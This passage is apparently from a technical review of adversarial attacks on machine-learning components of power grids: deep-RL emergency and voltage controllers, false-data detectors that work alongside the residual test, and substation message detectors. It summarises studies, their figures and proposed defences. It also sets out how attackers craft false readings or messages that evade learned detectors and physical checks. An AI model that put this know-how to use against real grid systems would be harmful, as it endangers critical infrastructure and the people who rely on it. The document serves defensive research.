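Machine learning is attractive for emergency control because the grid needs a fast response. PNNL, a US national laboratory, expects learned emergency control to act within seconds instead of minutes. In tests with models and data from the US utility PacifiCorp, the response time improved by about 20%. But nobody has time to check the input of a controller that acts within seconds.

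Wan, Zeng and Sun (2022), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Emergency Control*, attacked a deep reinforcement learning controller on a simulated 39-bus grid. After a fault, the controller reads the voltage at four buses and the remaining load at three of them, then decides how much load to shed at those three. The voltage has to recover to 0.95 per unit within four seconds. The researchers recorded the share of time the voltage was below the recovery standard.

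Five of the attacks were standard and did not aim at a particular action. Five others tried to make the controller shed no load. All ten changed the readings by the same amount, and the attacker knew the controller's parameters. The last two columns show results for defences that use older readings.

| Attack | Penalty without defence | Time below standard without defence | Time below standard, latest reading replaced | Time below standard, readings swapped |
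|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,301 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Five standard attacks | 5,719 to 9,539 | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.7 to 0.8% |
| Five attacks aimed at no load shedding | 17,202 to 27,158 | 27 to 39% | 0.7 to 16% | 3 to 18% |

The standard attacks more than doubled the penalty but barely affected voltage recovery. The penalty also counts load the controller sheds, so these attacks may have caused it to disconnect customers unnecessarily. The penalty alone therefore shows that the controller did worse, but not whether the grid was in danger.

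The targeted attacks also worked without knowledge of the controller's parameters. False readings calculated for one controller raised the share of time below standard by an average of 27 percentage points for a second controller and 15 for a third.

Both defences rely on grid data changing slowly. The controller's input includes a short history of readings, and an attacker gains most by altering the latest. One defence replaces the latest reading with the one in the history that differs from it most, and the other swaps the two. With no attack, the defences raised the penalty by only about 5%. Under attack, they prevented much of the harm, although the voltage could still be too low 16 or 18% of the time. Applying the replacement at every step reduced this to below 5% of the time.

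An attacker who knows about the defence could alter the whole history instead. Wan, Zeng and Sun argue that this would weaken the attack but did not test that claim. They kept the false values within limits on load and voltage and left a fuller treatment of physical constraints to later work. Their simulations stopped once the voltage had been too low for more than four seconds, so the results do not show whether a wider blackout would have followed.

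A false alarm that triggers load shedding can be as dangerous as a missed emergency. Tackett, Francis and colleagues (2025), in *Machine-Learning Driven Load Shedding to Mitigate Instability Attacks in Power Grids*, simulated attacks that use false feedback between parts of a grid to make it unstable. Disconnecting the load at one bus stopped one such attack but made another worse. In their test data, 1,962 of 2,561 load-shedding actions failed to stabilise the grid. The study did not attack a learned model, but its results show why pushing a controller to shed more load can cause harm.

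### Voltage violations and adversarial training

In a more recent experiment, reported in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, Chung and Zhang (2026) counted voltage violations directly. Their learned controller makes hourly decisions for batteries, solar inverters, capacitors and voltage regulators on a simulated distribution network. The attacker knows the controller's parameters and falsifies the voltage readings. The figures below cover about 1,200 hours.

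| | No attack | Fast gradient sign method | Projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average penalty | 7.11 | 23.34 | 19.96 |
| Total voltage violations | 650 | 3,000 | 5,437 |
| Violations per hour | 0.54 | 2.50 | 4.53 |

Projected gradient descent caused 81% more violations than the fast gradient sign method, yet the controller's penalty was lower. The penalty also covers power losses and equipment use, so it can fall while voltages get worse. The emergency controller's penalty was misleading in a similar way. Test reports for learned controllers therefore need to include physical results along with the reward.

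The attacker could change a voltage reading by up to 0.1, which is 10% of nominal if the readings are in per-unit values. Operators commonly allow voltages to vary by only 5% from nominal, so many of the false readings could have set off an ordinary voltage alarm.

As a defence, Chung and Zhang attacked the controller with projected gradient descent during its training. They started the attacks after 1,000 of the 9,000 training episodes, because strong attacks at the start can make training unstable. In their simulations, the retrained controller kept voltages stable under attack. Pan and colleagues also propose adversarial training for the competition controllers, to help them avoid actions that the grid cannot carry out.

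Adversarial training is harder for a controller than for an image classifier, whose developer can reuse the correct label of the original image. The developer of a controller has to find out which action works best over many steps when the readings may be false. A cautious action may be best when several true conditions could have produced the same reading, but it can cost more on every day without an attack.

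### Which inputs matter most in learned power-flow optimisation

Security-constrained optimal power flow also requires the grid to survive failures such as the loss of a line. *Physics-Constrained Vulnerability Assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based SCOPF* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) attacks a learned solver for this problem. Zhang and colleagues report that the false data had to pass the residual test and respect physical limits, and that the solver's performance fell by more than 10%. The physical constraints may explain why this fall was smaller than the layout controller's 32%, but differences in the tasks and measures may explain it equally well.

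An operator who cannot protect every input to a model would naturally start with those that most influence its output. *A Defense-Aware Explainable AI Framework for Feature-Level Vulnerability Analysis* (Chowdhury, Li and Wang, 2026) tested this idea on neural networks that turn the demand at each bus into generator settings. It measured influence with Shapley values. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that input is added to each possible combination of the other inputs.

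An influential input may also be easy to check. If demand at a large city normally rises and falls with demand nearby, a false value for the city stands out. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore trained an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal data, and measured how much each input affects its reconstruction. They then scored input $i$ by the ratio

$$V_i = \frac{\phi_i^{\text{output}}}{\phi_i^{\text{detector}}},$$

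where the two $\phi$ terms are its Shapley values for the generator settings and for the autoencoder. A high score means that an input has a large effect and that changes to it are hard to detect.

To check the scores, they found the largest change to each input that a detector missed and measured how far that change moved the generator settings. They repeated this with six detectors and 5,000 operating conditions. The table shows how many of the truly most vulnerable 20% of inputs each ranking identified.

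| Test system | Inputs | Ranking by influence alone | Ranking by the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-bus | 44 | 56 to 67% | 78 to 89% |
| 57-bus | 84 | 29 to 41% | 82 to 94% |
| 118-bus | 198 | 20 to 28% | 73 to 78% |

On the 118-bus system, ranking inputs by influence was hardly better than chance, since picking a fifth of them at random would find about 20% of the vulnerable ones. An operator who protected the most influential inputs there would leave most of the vulnerable ones exposed.

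A large change in generator settings does not necessarily mean that the neural network has made a mistake, because the cheapest settings should change when reported demand rises, and a conventional solver would respond to the false figure too. Chowdhury and colleagues did not apply the new settings to a simulated grid, so they did not measure overloads, bad voltages or lost supply. They also altered only one input at a time. But an attacker who falsifies several demands together could preserve the usual relations between them and change inputs that look well protected in this ranking.

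## Simulations of learned detectors that work alongside the physical check

Forecasters and controllers help run the grid, and an attacker misleads them to disturb it. A learned detector is used only to recognise false data. It would work alongside the residual test, which false data pass if they obey the laws of power flow. An attacker would therefore need false readings that obey these laws, that the detector labels normal, and that still mislead the operator.

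### What a detector adds to the residual test

The residual test compares readings with one another but not with past readings. In the triangle example, the false readings showed bus 3 drawing 110 megawatts instead of 80 and left no residual. If that bus has never drawn more than 90 megawatts at that time of day, 110 is suspicious, although it is physically possible. A learned detector can pick up patterns like this from examples of normal and false readings.

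Sayghe and colleagues describe the limits of other statistical methods. One method, which compares the distribution of new readings with that of old ones, can miss a small error in a single angle. Others, based on probability models, cannot detect an attacker who replaces current readings with old ones from the same distribution.

Learned detectors do not fully solve the problem of replayed readings either. A complete set of readings from last Tuesday at noon describes a real, normal condition of the grid, so a detector that examines one set at a time cannot tell it from a current set. The detectors that Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor simulated work this way. A detector that also used the sequence of readings might detect the switch to old readings. Still, an attacker who replays old readings can show the operator only conditions that have occurred, which limits the damage.

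Learned detectors are attractive mainly because they cost little. *Towards Adversarial-Resilient Deep Neural Networks for False Data Injection Attack Detection* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2021) points out that a detector is usually just software, which a control centre can run without new equipment. An operator could instead encrypt the data from existing meters or install phasor measurement units, but both require work across a large territory.

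### Passing both checks

Write $c$ for the false change in the voltage angles that the attacker wants the operator to accept. The readings $z + Hc$ pass the residual test, but a good detector $f$ labels them false. The attacker therefore needs a further change, $\Delta c$, that turns the label to normal. Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor look for the smallest one:

$$\min_{\Delta c} \ \|\Delta c\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f\big(z + H(c + \Delta c)\big) = \text{normal}.$$

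Both parts of the falsification are consistent, so the residual stays the same. In the simulations, the attacker can adjust only the angles that the original false data already changed.

These conditions remove most of the freedom that an attacker has with images. In the DC model of the 118-bus system, the detector receives 490 readings, which an attacker could alter in 490 independent ways if they were pixels in an image. But the readings depend on only 117 unknown angles, so an attacker who can reach half of those angles can alter the readings in about 58 independent ways. Against a linear model with weights in a random direction, a perturbation of a given size would then have about a third of the effect it would have without these restrictions.

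A larger consistent perturbation could make up for that loss, but the need to mislead the control centre limits the attacker more. The problem above always has a useless solution, $\Delta c = -c$, which cancels the original false data. The control centre then receives the true readings, which pass the physical check and which a good detector labels normal.

A success rate therefore means little without a measure of how much of the original falsification survives. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2021) introduced one in *Joint Adversarial Example and False Data Injection Attacks for State Estimation in Power Systems*. Their change of attack intensity (CAI) is the size of the false data after the further change, divided by the size before it:

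$$\text{CAI} = \frac{\|H(c + \Delta c)\|}{\|Hc\|}.$$

A CAI of 1 means the falsification is as large as the attacker first intended, and 0 means none of it is left.

### Why image attacks set off the alarm

Zografopoulos and colleagues say that early studies mostly carried over methods from image recognition, and cite *Adversarial Examples on Power Systems State Estimation* by Sayghe, Anubi and Konstantinou (2020) as an example. Attacks made this way may evade the learned detector but fail the residual test. Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor give a later example by Huang and Li (2022), whose attacks could bypass only the learned detector.

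*Analysis of Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks in Power Systems* by Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) applies the fast gradient sign method to an image classifier and to a detector of false data, and Zografopoulos and colleagues reproduce the comparison in their report. As the perturbation grew, the attack on the image classifier quickly became more successful, while a standard measure of image similarity fell only slightly. Against the false data detector, the success rate stayed low and the residual rose steadily, crossing the alarm threshold before the attack became likely to succeed.

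A rough calculation shows how little room the residual test leaves. Suppose an attack changes every reading by $e$, up or down, with signs unrelated to the network's equations. If every meter has the same typical error $\sigma$ and the grid has $k$ spare readings, the average value of the sum $J$ rises from $k$ to

$$k\left(1 + \frac{e^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The table applies this to the two DC test systems that Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor use, with a threshold that gives a false alarm 1% of the time.

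| Test system | Readings | Spare readings | Alarm threshold for $J$ | Change per reading at which average $J$ reaches the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-bus | 54 | 41 | 65 | 0.76 $\sigma$ |
| 118-bus | 490 | 373 | 439 | 0.42 $\sigma$ |

The limit is tighter on the larger grid because ordinary meter errors average out over more readings, so the threshold can be set closer to the normal value. In both cases the attack has to stay below the typical error of a single meter.

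An image attacker also has an easier starting point, a genuine photograph that needs to change only enough for the classifier to mislabel it. The grid attacker starts with readings that already contain a deliberate falsification, often much larger than meter error, and changes smaller than meter error may be too weak to hide that falsification.

The comparison is good evidence that a method designed for images works poorly on the grid. It is weaker evidence that learned detectors are safe, because the fast gradient sign method does not enforce the power flow equations.

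### What success costs the attacker

Attackers who build those equations into the attack do much better. In *ConAML*, perturbations consistent with the equations evaded a learned detector on a 39-bus grid most of the time. Tian, Wang and colleagues adapted the Carlini and Wagner attack, a stronger method from image classification that keeps the perturbation as small as possible. Their version passed both the learned detector and the physical check.

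Zografopoulos and colleagues report that a higher success rate generally came with a lower CAI, meaning that the attacker had to give up more of the false data's effect to hide the data more reliably. Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor found that larger original falsifications had a lower CAI after evasion. The defences they tested also caught attempts to hide larger falsifications more often.

In the triangle, for instance, an attacker who wants to show 30 megawatts of extra demand at bus 3 might have to reduce this to 20 to evade the detector. Both false flows then rise by 0.10 instead of 0.15, and the CAI is 0.67. The operator still receives false information, but it is less damaging.

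The CAI is a crude measure because it compares only the sizes of changes. Suppose the attacker first raises $P_{23}$ and $P_{13}$ by 0.15, then switches to raising $P_{12}$ and $P_{13}$ by 0.15 to evade the detector. Both changes are consistent and have the same size, so the CAI is exactly 1. But the false extra demand at bus 3 has fallen from 30 megawatts to 15, so an attacker who wanted the operator to misjudge bus 3 has lost half of the effect. Bus 2 also now appears to draw 5 megawatts when it supplies 10. A better test would run dispatch or contingency analysis on the false state and compare the operator's decisions.

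People who attack image classifiers rarely face this trade-off, but people who disguise attacks to evade other detectors would. For example, someone who rewrites a fraudulent email to get past a spam filter also has to keep the part that deceives the reader.

### An attacker with only local data

Most of these studies assume an attacker who knows the detector's parameters and the whole grid. *HKD-ACPA* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2026) assumes a much less informed attacker, who knows the layout of one area and has past readings from it and its surroundings. This attacker has also intercepted the detector's past outputs from communication channels, but cannot query the detector or learn its parameters.

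The detector in this study, a group of three neural networks, has the different task of identifying which transmission lines an attacker has disconnected or altered. The attacker also blocks the readings from the affected area and falsifies a few just outside it, so the detector has to work from the readings that still arrive.

Ren and colleagues tested the attack on simulated 30-bus and 118-bus systems, with 1,000 cases each. The attacker trained a surrogate model on the intercepted data and could alter at most nine readings, generally by no more than 25% each. In the last two rows of the table, success means hiding at least one attacked line in a case where the detector had originally found them all.

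| | 30-bus | 118-bus |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked lines that the detector missed, before and after | 30% → 44% | 25% → 33% |
| Intact lines that it reported as attacked, before and after | 5% → 50% | 30% → 42% |
| Success rate of the attack | 74% | 46% |
| Success rate of random changes | 24% | 25% |

The attack did far better than random changes, so limited knowledge can be enough. In eight of ten comparisons, made with different limits on the number of altered readings, it also beat two attacks that query the detector. On the 30-bus system, false alarms rose more than missed lines did. False alarms could lead an operator to send repair crews to lines that are working normally.

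Even without false readings, the detector found every attacked line in only 258 of the 1,000 cases on the 30-bus system and 408 on the 118-bus system. The simulation assumes that the attacker has access to the detector's past outputs, which would be hard to get because a detector inside a control room would not normally send its results over channels that outsiders can intercept.

More importantly for a system that uses both checks, Ren and colleagues do not report whether the false readings would pass the residual test. Changing a few readings by up to 25% could easily make them conflict with the others, although blocking the area's readings leaves fewer to compare them with. The study therefore supports the claim that an attacker can mislead a learned model with local data, but not the claim that they can pass both checks. Ren and colleagues suggest checking readings for consistency with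 power flow as a defence, along with authenticating readings from the buses around a vulnerable area and giving out less detailed detector results.

### Defences borrowed from image recognition

Li and colleagues examined three established defences and concluded that none works well for detecting false data. One adds a second neural network to separate perturbed inputs from normal ones. This can work on images because the perturbations leave unusual statistical traces. But disguised false data on the grid obey the same equations as any other consistent readings, so there is little difference for the second network to detect.

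Another defence, distillation, trains a new neural network on the outputs of an old one to make the new network's responses smoother. It is meant for small perturbations. Riya, Hoque and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pseudo-Feature Padding* that this makes it a poor fit for the grid, where an attacker cares more about passing the residual test than about keeping the change small.

The third is adversarial training. Zhang and Sikdar's *Adversarial Machine Learning Against False Data Injection Attack Detection for Smart Grid* studies attacks on detectors for demand response, in which a utility varies its prices to shift consumption. Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor cite this work as an example of adversarial training on the grid.

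Estimates of how much adversarial training helps vary widely. Riya and colleagues found that it raised the share of attacks detected from 30–40% to 59–64%. In tests by Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor, adversarially trained detectors caught no attacks. Both studies gave the attacker knowledge of the detector, but they used different attacks and different limits on which readings the attacker could alter. A detection rate measured against one attack is therefore a poor guide to the rate against another.

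### Padding the input

As an alternative, Li and colleagues proposed random input padding, which adds extra entries to the detector's input at random during both training and use. In simulations on the 118-bus system, it made attacks much less effective and otherwise had little effect on detection. Riya, Hoque and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects of False Data Injection Attacks in Power Grid*, built a similar defence as an extra layer in front of the neural network, and reported that even large amounts of padding barely affected the network's performance.

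The earlier example of a linear model with 100 inputs suggests why padding might help. In that example, changes of 0.01 that all matched the signs of the weights shifted the score by 0.1. If padding moves each reading to a different place in the input, each change is multiplied by a different weight. About half of the signs no longer match, so most of the effects cancel and the typical shift drops to 0.01, as with random noise.

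The padding in these two studies has fixed values, such as zeros. *Pseudo-Feature Padding*, by Riya and colleagues, uses realistic values instead. For each set of readings, a tree-based model finds the readings that matter least to the classification. The defence then draws new values from the usual distributions of those readings and adds them to the input, so the detector receives different extra values each time.

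The detectors were trained on 40,000 simulated sets of readings, half of them false, and tested on 1,000 generated attacks. The attacker knew the detector and its training data but not the padding. The table shows the share of attacks each detector caught.

| Defence | 14-bus | 30-bus | 118-bus | 300-bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 30.4% | 39.7% | 40.0% |
| Distillation | 45.7% | 42.6% | 40.2% | 48.3% |
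| Adversarial training | 62.0% | 58.7% | 60.1% | 64.4% |
| Padding with zeros | 93.5% | 93.1% | 93.7% | 95.0% |
| Padding with realistic values | 94.2% | 92.0% | 93.4% | 96.1% |

Padding did far better than adversarial training, but using realistic values instead of zeros improved detection by only 0.1 percentage points, averaged over the four systems. With 1,000 attacks, chance alone could produce differences of about one point. Riya and colleagues argue that an attacker who knows about the zeros could exploit them, which is plausible, but they did not test such an attacker.

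The added computing time is modest. Training took 35 seconds instead of 10, about as long as adversarial training, and classifying a set of readings took 0.9 milliseconds instead of 0.8.

Riya and colleagues also argue mathematically that padding makes consistent false data inconsistent. They treat the padding as extra columns in the matrix $H$, which alters the set of undetectable changes. But extra columns can only enlarge that set, because the matrix can still produce every reading it could before. Every change of the form $Hc$ therefore remains undetectable. In any case, the padding goes into the detector's input, while the residual test still uses the original readings and the original $H$. The defence can make the detector harder to mislead, but it does not strengthen the physical check.

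The biggest gap in the simulations is that the attacker doesn't know about the padding. An attacker who knew that the extra values are random could look for a perturbation that works for most sets of values. Riya and colleagues expect the defence to hold against attackers who adapt, but leave testing this to future work. Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor, by contrast, say that a sophisticated attacker can bypass random padding, although they did not include it in their comparison.

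### Changing the detector and the grid

Moving-target defence can make the attacker's knowledge of the detector out of date, as well as their copy of $H$. Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor tested both kinds of defence, separately and together.

They replace the single neural network detector with a pool of ten. They make ten copies of one trained network and change the parameters of each at random by up to 10%. Then they retrain the copies on false data of different sizes and use adversarial training on some of them. The ten networks vote on each set of readings, and the operator regularly replaces the whole pool.

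Voting helps only if the networks make different mistakes. Suppose an attack misleads each network 30% of the time. If their errors were independent, six or more of the ten would be wrong at once less than 5% of the time. If every attack that misled one network misled them all, the vote would be wrong 30% of the time, the same as for a single network. Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor found that as the pool grew, an attack that evaded one network was less likely to evade another, and detection improved. Adversarially training more of the networks also helped, up to about six of the ten. With six, the pool detected 94.2% of attacks on the 14-bus system.

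The physical part of the defence uses devices on seven of the 14-bus system's 20 lines to change the lines' reactance. The operator then has to retrain the detector, because the new reactances also change normal readings. The table gives the results on this system and the increase in generation cost.

| Defence | Attacks detected | Time to prepare | Increase in operating cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool with six adversarially trained networks | 94.2% | 64 minutes | None |
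| Residual test with large reactance changes | Over 99% | None | 1.6% |
| One retrained detector with large reactance changes | Over 99% | 19 seconds | 1.6% |
| Pool with no adversarial training, slightly smaller reactance changes | Over 99% | 18 minutes | 0.96% |
| Pool with one adversarially trained network, small reactance changes | Over 99% | 26 minutes | 0.1% |

An operator willing to pay 1.6% more to run the grid would not need a learned detector, because large reactance changes make the residual test effective on its own. With the pool, small changes are enough. On a grid that costs $1.7 million a day to run, like the simulated Swiss one, the pool would cut the increase from about $27,000 a day to $1,700, which the operator pays whether or not anyone attacks.

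These costs leave out the devices themselves, which Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor assume the grid already has. They also tested the defence only on simulated grids of up to 118 buses. On the largest, with the full nonlinear model, their timings imply that preparing a pool takes about 94 minutes with one adversarially trained network and almost three hours with six. Earlier research they cite estimated that changing the reactances every few hours is enough, and the operator can prepare the next pool between changes. But preparing a pool could take much longer for a real transmission grid with thousands of buses. The defence also only raises an alarm, without identifying which meters the attacker has compromised.

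### Fixed defences and an attacker who adapts

Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor also compared their method with other defences. The table gives the share of attacks that each one detected.

| Defence | 14-bus | 30-bus | 118-bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed: distillation, gradient masking or adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random changes to the detector's parameters | 88.0% | 91.8% | 79.8% |
| An earlier method that uses several detectors | 84.4% | 72.3% | 91.5% |
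| Small reactance changes alone | 9% | 2% | 5% |
| Pool of detectors with small reactance changes | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Gradient masking hides how a model's output responds to small changes in its input, information that many attacks rely on. But it may not move the boundary between inputs the model classifies as normal and those it classifies as false, so an attacker who locates the boundary another way can still cross it. Adversarial training does move the boundary, but the boundary stays fixed afterward.

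An attacker with a copy of a fixed detector can try false readings on it until some pass, and the operator never learns of the failed attempts. Zografopoulos and colleagues add that grids are especially exposed to this because state estimation runs continuously for years. An attacker has a long time to study both the detector and the grid, and what they learn stays useful. Changing the detector regularly shortens that time, because readings that passed on an old copy may fail in the control room.

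The zeros in the table exaggerate the difference, however. As long as the detector labels true readings as normal, an attacker who knows it completely can always evade it by cancelling most or all of the original falsification. The test therefore almost guarantees a detection rate near zero. The comparison does not report the CAI for each fixed defence. If adversarial training forced an attacker to reduce 30 megawatts of false demand to 3, the operator would be much better off, but the detection rate would still be 0%.

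The attackers in the comparison also knew more about the fixed defences than about the pool. Against the fixed defences, they knew the detector's current parameters. Against the pool, they knew only the original network from which it was built and, when the reactances changed, the old $H$. The high detection rates show that outdated knowledge is much less useful to an attacker. They do not show that ten networks are hard to mislead for an attacker who knows all ten.

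How long an attacker's knowledge stays outdated depends on their access. An outsider who must work out the new reactances from intercepted readings may need hours, and by then the operator can change them again. An attacker with access to the control centre's computers could copy the new settings and the new pool as soon as they take effect.

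## Laboratory tests with substation signals and network traffic

State estimation and the residual test run in a control centre, on readings that may be several seconds old. In a substation, a protective relay measures the current or voltage on a line and opens a circuit breaker if it detects a fault, such as a short circuit. It acts within a fraction of a second on a few local measurements, so it can disconnect a line before the control centre has run any checks. Researchers have tested machine-learning components for substations with real relays, recorded network traffic and signals from working grids, but rarely with more than one of these at a time.

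### Protocol rules and milliseconds

In a digital substation, relays and sensors exchange messages over an Ethernet network instead of through separate wires. Most of these messages follow the international standard IEC 61850. A message to open a breaker has to arrive within about three milliseconds, and its basic format includes no encryption or proof of who sent it.

*Evasive attacks against autoencoder-based cyberattack detection systems in power systems* (Khaw, Jahromi and colleagues, 2024) describes what an attacker must achieve. A false message must get past any network monitoring software and reach the intended device, its contents must evade the learned detector, and the device must then do something harmful, such as disconnecting a healthy line.

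Protocol rules constrain substation messages somewhat as the laws of power flow constrain meter readings. *Anomaly Detection in IEC-61850 GOOSE Networks* (2026) describes substation traffic as highly structured and deterministic, so a simple program can check whether each message correctly follows the previous one. This check is stricter than the residual test because it doesn't have to allow for measurement noise. But a false message can still follow all the protocol rules, just as false readings can satisfy the power flow equations.

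Defenders also face time limits. According to *Evaluation of Real-Time Mitigation Techniques for Cyber Security in IEC 61850* (2025), researchers have widely studied machine learning for detecting these attacks but have not designed it to meet the required delivery times. The paper favours rule-based checks combined with authentication codes, which let a device verify the sender.

### A false fault that looks genuine

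Khaw and colleagues attacked a detector that protects a relay from false current readings. The detector is an autoencoder that takes 240 successive measurements, reconstructs them, and raises an alarm when the error is large. It must not flag the sudden high currents of a genuine fault, because the relay needs to respond to them.

The team simulated three substations, four transmission lines and the communication network together, without a physical relay. Crude false currents tripped a simulated line when no detector was present. The autoencoder caught all of these attacks without a false alarm.

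The attacker then used the autoencoder's parameters to disguise the false signals, and the detection rate fell from 100% to zero. The disguised currents were still above the relay's threshold, so the relay would trip. Khaw and colleagues do not say how many signals they tried.

The attack succeeded when the attacker started from a fault simulated on a much smaller grid, without knowing the layout of the target substation or the properties of its generator. Starting from normal current readings scaled up to a high value did not work, even with full knowledge of the autoencoder. The false signal also had to look right in every overlapping window of 240 measurements, because jumps between separately calculated windows made it detectable.

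These conditions are harder to meet than those for altering a single image, but the attacker needs to falsify only a few readings. Khaw and colleagues contrast substations with water plants, where a detector can collect data from all sensors at a slow rate and an attacker may have to falsify readings from most of them. A relay's detector has only a few local measurements to compare. Readings from the other end of the line might show that no fault had occurred, but waiting for them takes time. The redundant readings that protect state estimation therefore do little to help a relay's detector.

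Khaw and colleagues did not test any defences. They note that adversarial training may need changes to work for an autoencoder, which learns without labels. They recommend keeping the model and information about the substation confidential.

### Attacks that did not affect real relays

A hardware-in-the-loop test connects real devices to a simulated grid, so researchers can see whether the devices respond to an attack. A group at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology built a digital substation this way. In *Masquerading IEC 61850 GOOSE Protocol*, Alberto, Sánchez and colleagues (2025) demonstrated that a false message could open a breaker, and proposed two detectors, one learned and one based on rules.

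The group's next paper, *GOOSEIDRS* (Alberto, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026), reports that several attacks common in the literature, such as resending old messages or flooding the network, caused no observable misoperation of protection devices under realistic conditions. Messages that impersonated a legitimate device and obeyed the protocol did cause misoperation. A detector trained on the first kind of attack may therefore score well on traffic that would not have harmed the grid.

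The 2026 tests used relays from Siemens, GE and Hitachi Energy. The learned detector, a set of decision trees, missed six of 50,070 false messages and raised seven false alarms on 252,168 genuine ones. At one message per second, it would raise about two false alarms a day, which matters because the system responds to alarms automatically.

Most of the messages used to produce these figures were synthetic. The team expanded a recording of a few hours into about a million messages and split them at random into training and test data, so the two sets were probably very similar. Alberto and colleagues say the detector needs recalibration at each new substation.

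Classifying a message took 0.049 milliseconds on average, well within the time limit. In 94 live trials, the median time from detection to the recorded response was 7.8 milliseconds, and the longest was 101.5. Only nine trials met the team's four-millisecond response target. The model's speed is therefore no longer the main obstacle, but a breaker could open before the system corrects a false command.

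The Karlsruhe tests show what real relays accept, but they did not include an attacker who adjusts messages to evade the detector. The autoencoder study shows how a learned detector can fail, but none of these studies examined such failures together with the responses of real relays.

### Altered tables and real traffic

Intrusion detectors look for attacks in network or sensor data. Most tests of them start from a recording of this data, which software turns into a table with one row per event and one column per feature. The researcher then alters numbers in the table. A real attacker would have to produce messages or signals that lead to those altered numbers, which may be impossible.

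Sánchez, Elbez and Hagenmeyer (2024), in *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids*, ran an initial experiment on traffic recorded in a Karlsruhe substation testbed. The detectors used six features. The team made the same change to every possible pair of features and found that changing the two with the most influence on the model did the most damage. Unlike the vulnerability ranking for learned power-flow solvers, the experiment did not account for how easily a detector could catch each change.

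It built on earlier work with the same recording, which had kept every altered value within the observed range. That limit rules out absurd values but still allows impossible combinations. Sánchez and colleagues point out that the earlier work never turned the altered features into a working attack, and list doing so as an open problem for substations.

In *Penetrating the Power Grid*, Mutua, Nadjm-Tehrani and Matoušek (2025) criticise studies that give the attacker full knowledge of the model or unlimited attempts. They set out to test a more realistic attacker, an insider who knows which features the detector uses and can record traffic but does not know the model. The attacker trains surrogate models on one half of the data, and the defender trains the real detectors on the other.

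The data come from a public collection by Mississippi State University and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recorded on a scaled-down power system with two generators and four breakers. The table gives the accuracy of three detectors under the fast gradient sign method and under a saliency-map attack, which alters only the most influential features.

| Detector | Clean data | Gradient sign, smallest change | Gradient sign, largest change | Saliency-map attack |
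|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees built in sequence) | 94.6% | 92.4% | 72.0% | 70.9% |
| Random forest (decision trees that vote) | 84.7% | 82.7% | 68.0% | 64.2% |
| Naive Bayes (a simple probability model) | 57.4% | 55.3% | 32.1% | 29.3% |

Half of the test events were attacks, so guessing would give 50% accuracy, and Naive Bayes was hardly useful to begin with. Mutua and colleagues do not give a separate detection rate for attacks. If they altered only the attack events, XGBoost's drop from 94.6% to 72.0% means it missed an additional 45% of the attacks. That would be a serious loss against an attacker who does not know the model.

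The paper states that the altered data respect the constraints of the domain, but it describes no check of the physics. The data would have allowed one. Each of the four phasor measurement units supplies 29 values. Twelve are the sizes and angles of the voltages and currents in the three phases of the line. Another twelve, known as sequence components, follow from these by fixed formulas. The zero-sequence voltage, for instance, is

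$$V_0 = \tfrac{1}{3}(V_a + V_b + V_c),$$

where the three terms on the right are the phase voltages, written as complex numbers. Two more values describe the impedance, which is voltage divided by current. Software could therefore recalculate 14 of the 29 values and compare them with the reported ones. An attack that changes each column separately would usually make them disagree. How many of the successful attacks would survive such a comparison is unknown.

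Mutua and colleagues did not test a defence, but others have tested defences for similar detectors. *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Cybersecurity Defences in Industrial Control Systems* (2020) added a fifth of the altered samples to the training data, which helped a random forest more than a single decision tree. *Development of an Edge Resilient ML Ensemble to Tolerate ICS Adversarial Attacks* (2024) tested an ensemble of models on the Mississippi State and Oak Ridge data. That defence assumes that the false data reach only a minority of the models, but an attacker who alters the readings at their source could reach more.

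### When a classifier loses some of its inputs

An attacker may be able to block a reading without being able to falsify it. Ozdagli, Barreto and Koutsoukos (2020), in *@PAD*, studied this case at Vanderbilt University with the same public data. Their small neural network labels a disturbance as an attack or a normal event. They assumed the control centre records a blocked reading as zero. The attacker knows the neural network's parameters and chooses which of the 128 inputs to block to hide an attack.

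| Inputs lost | Accuracy, original network | Accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.2% | 80.8 to 82.7% |
| 1 | 31.1% | 39.2% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 26.1% |
| 6 | 12.8% | 19.5% |

Losing one input cut the share of attacks detected from 91% to 26%, and adversarial training raised it only to 34%. The retrained network was about 80% accurate when the lost input was chosen to mislead the original network. It had learned to handle the old attacks, but the attacker could find new ones, as with the power-quality classifier.

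The network performed poorly even with all its inputs. It labelled 113 of 220 normal events as attacks, and labelling every event an attack would have been 78% accurate. Ozdagli and colleagues did not compare losing the chosen inputs with losing random ones, so the experiment does not show how ordinary meter failures would affect the network.

Recording a lost reading as zero also makes the attack stronger than it would be against a system that handles missing readings. A zero voltage on a line carrying power is an obvious error, and control systems can mark a reading as missing. A developer could substitute the last good value or train the model to work without the input. But a failed measurement unit could remove all 29 of its values at once, far more than the six in the largest test.

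### Recorded disturbances from the US grid

Classifiers of larger disturbances have had better data. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Network-based Power System Event Classification Models*, Cheng, Yamashita and Yu used 12-second recordings from phasor measurement units on the two largest US grids, the Eastern and Western Interconnections. The labels came from utilities' logs and covered more than 1,100 events on each grid, such as line faults and generator failures. The recordings were real, but the researchers calculated the attacks afterwards on a computer.

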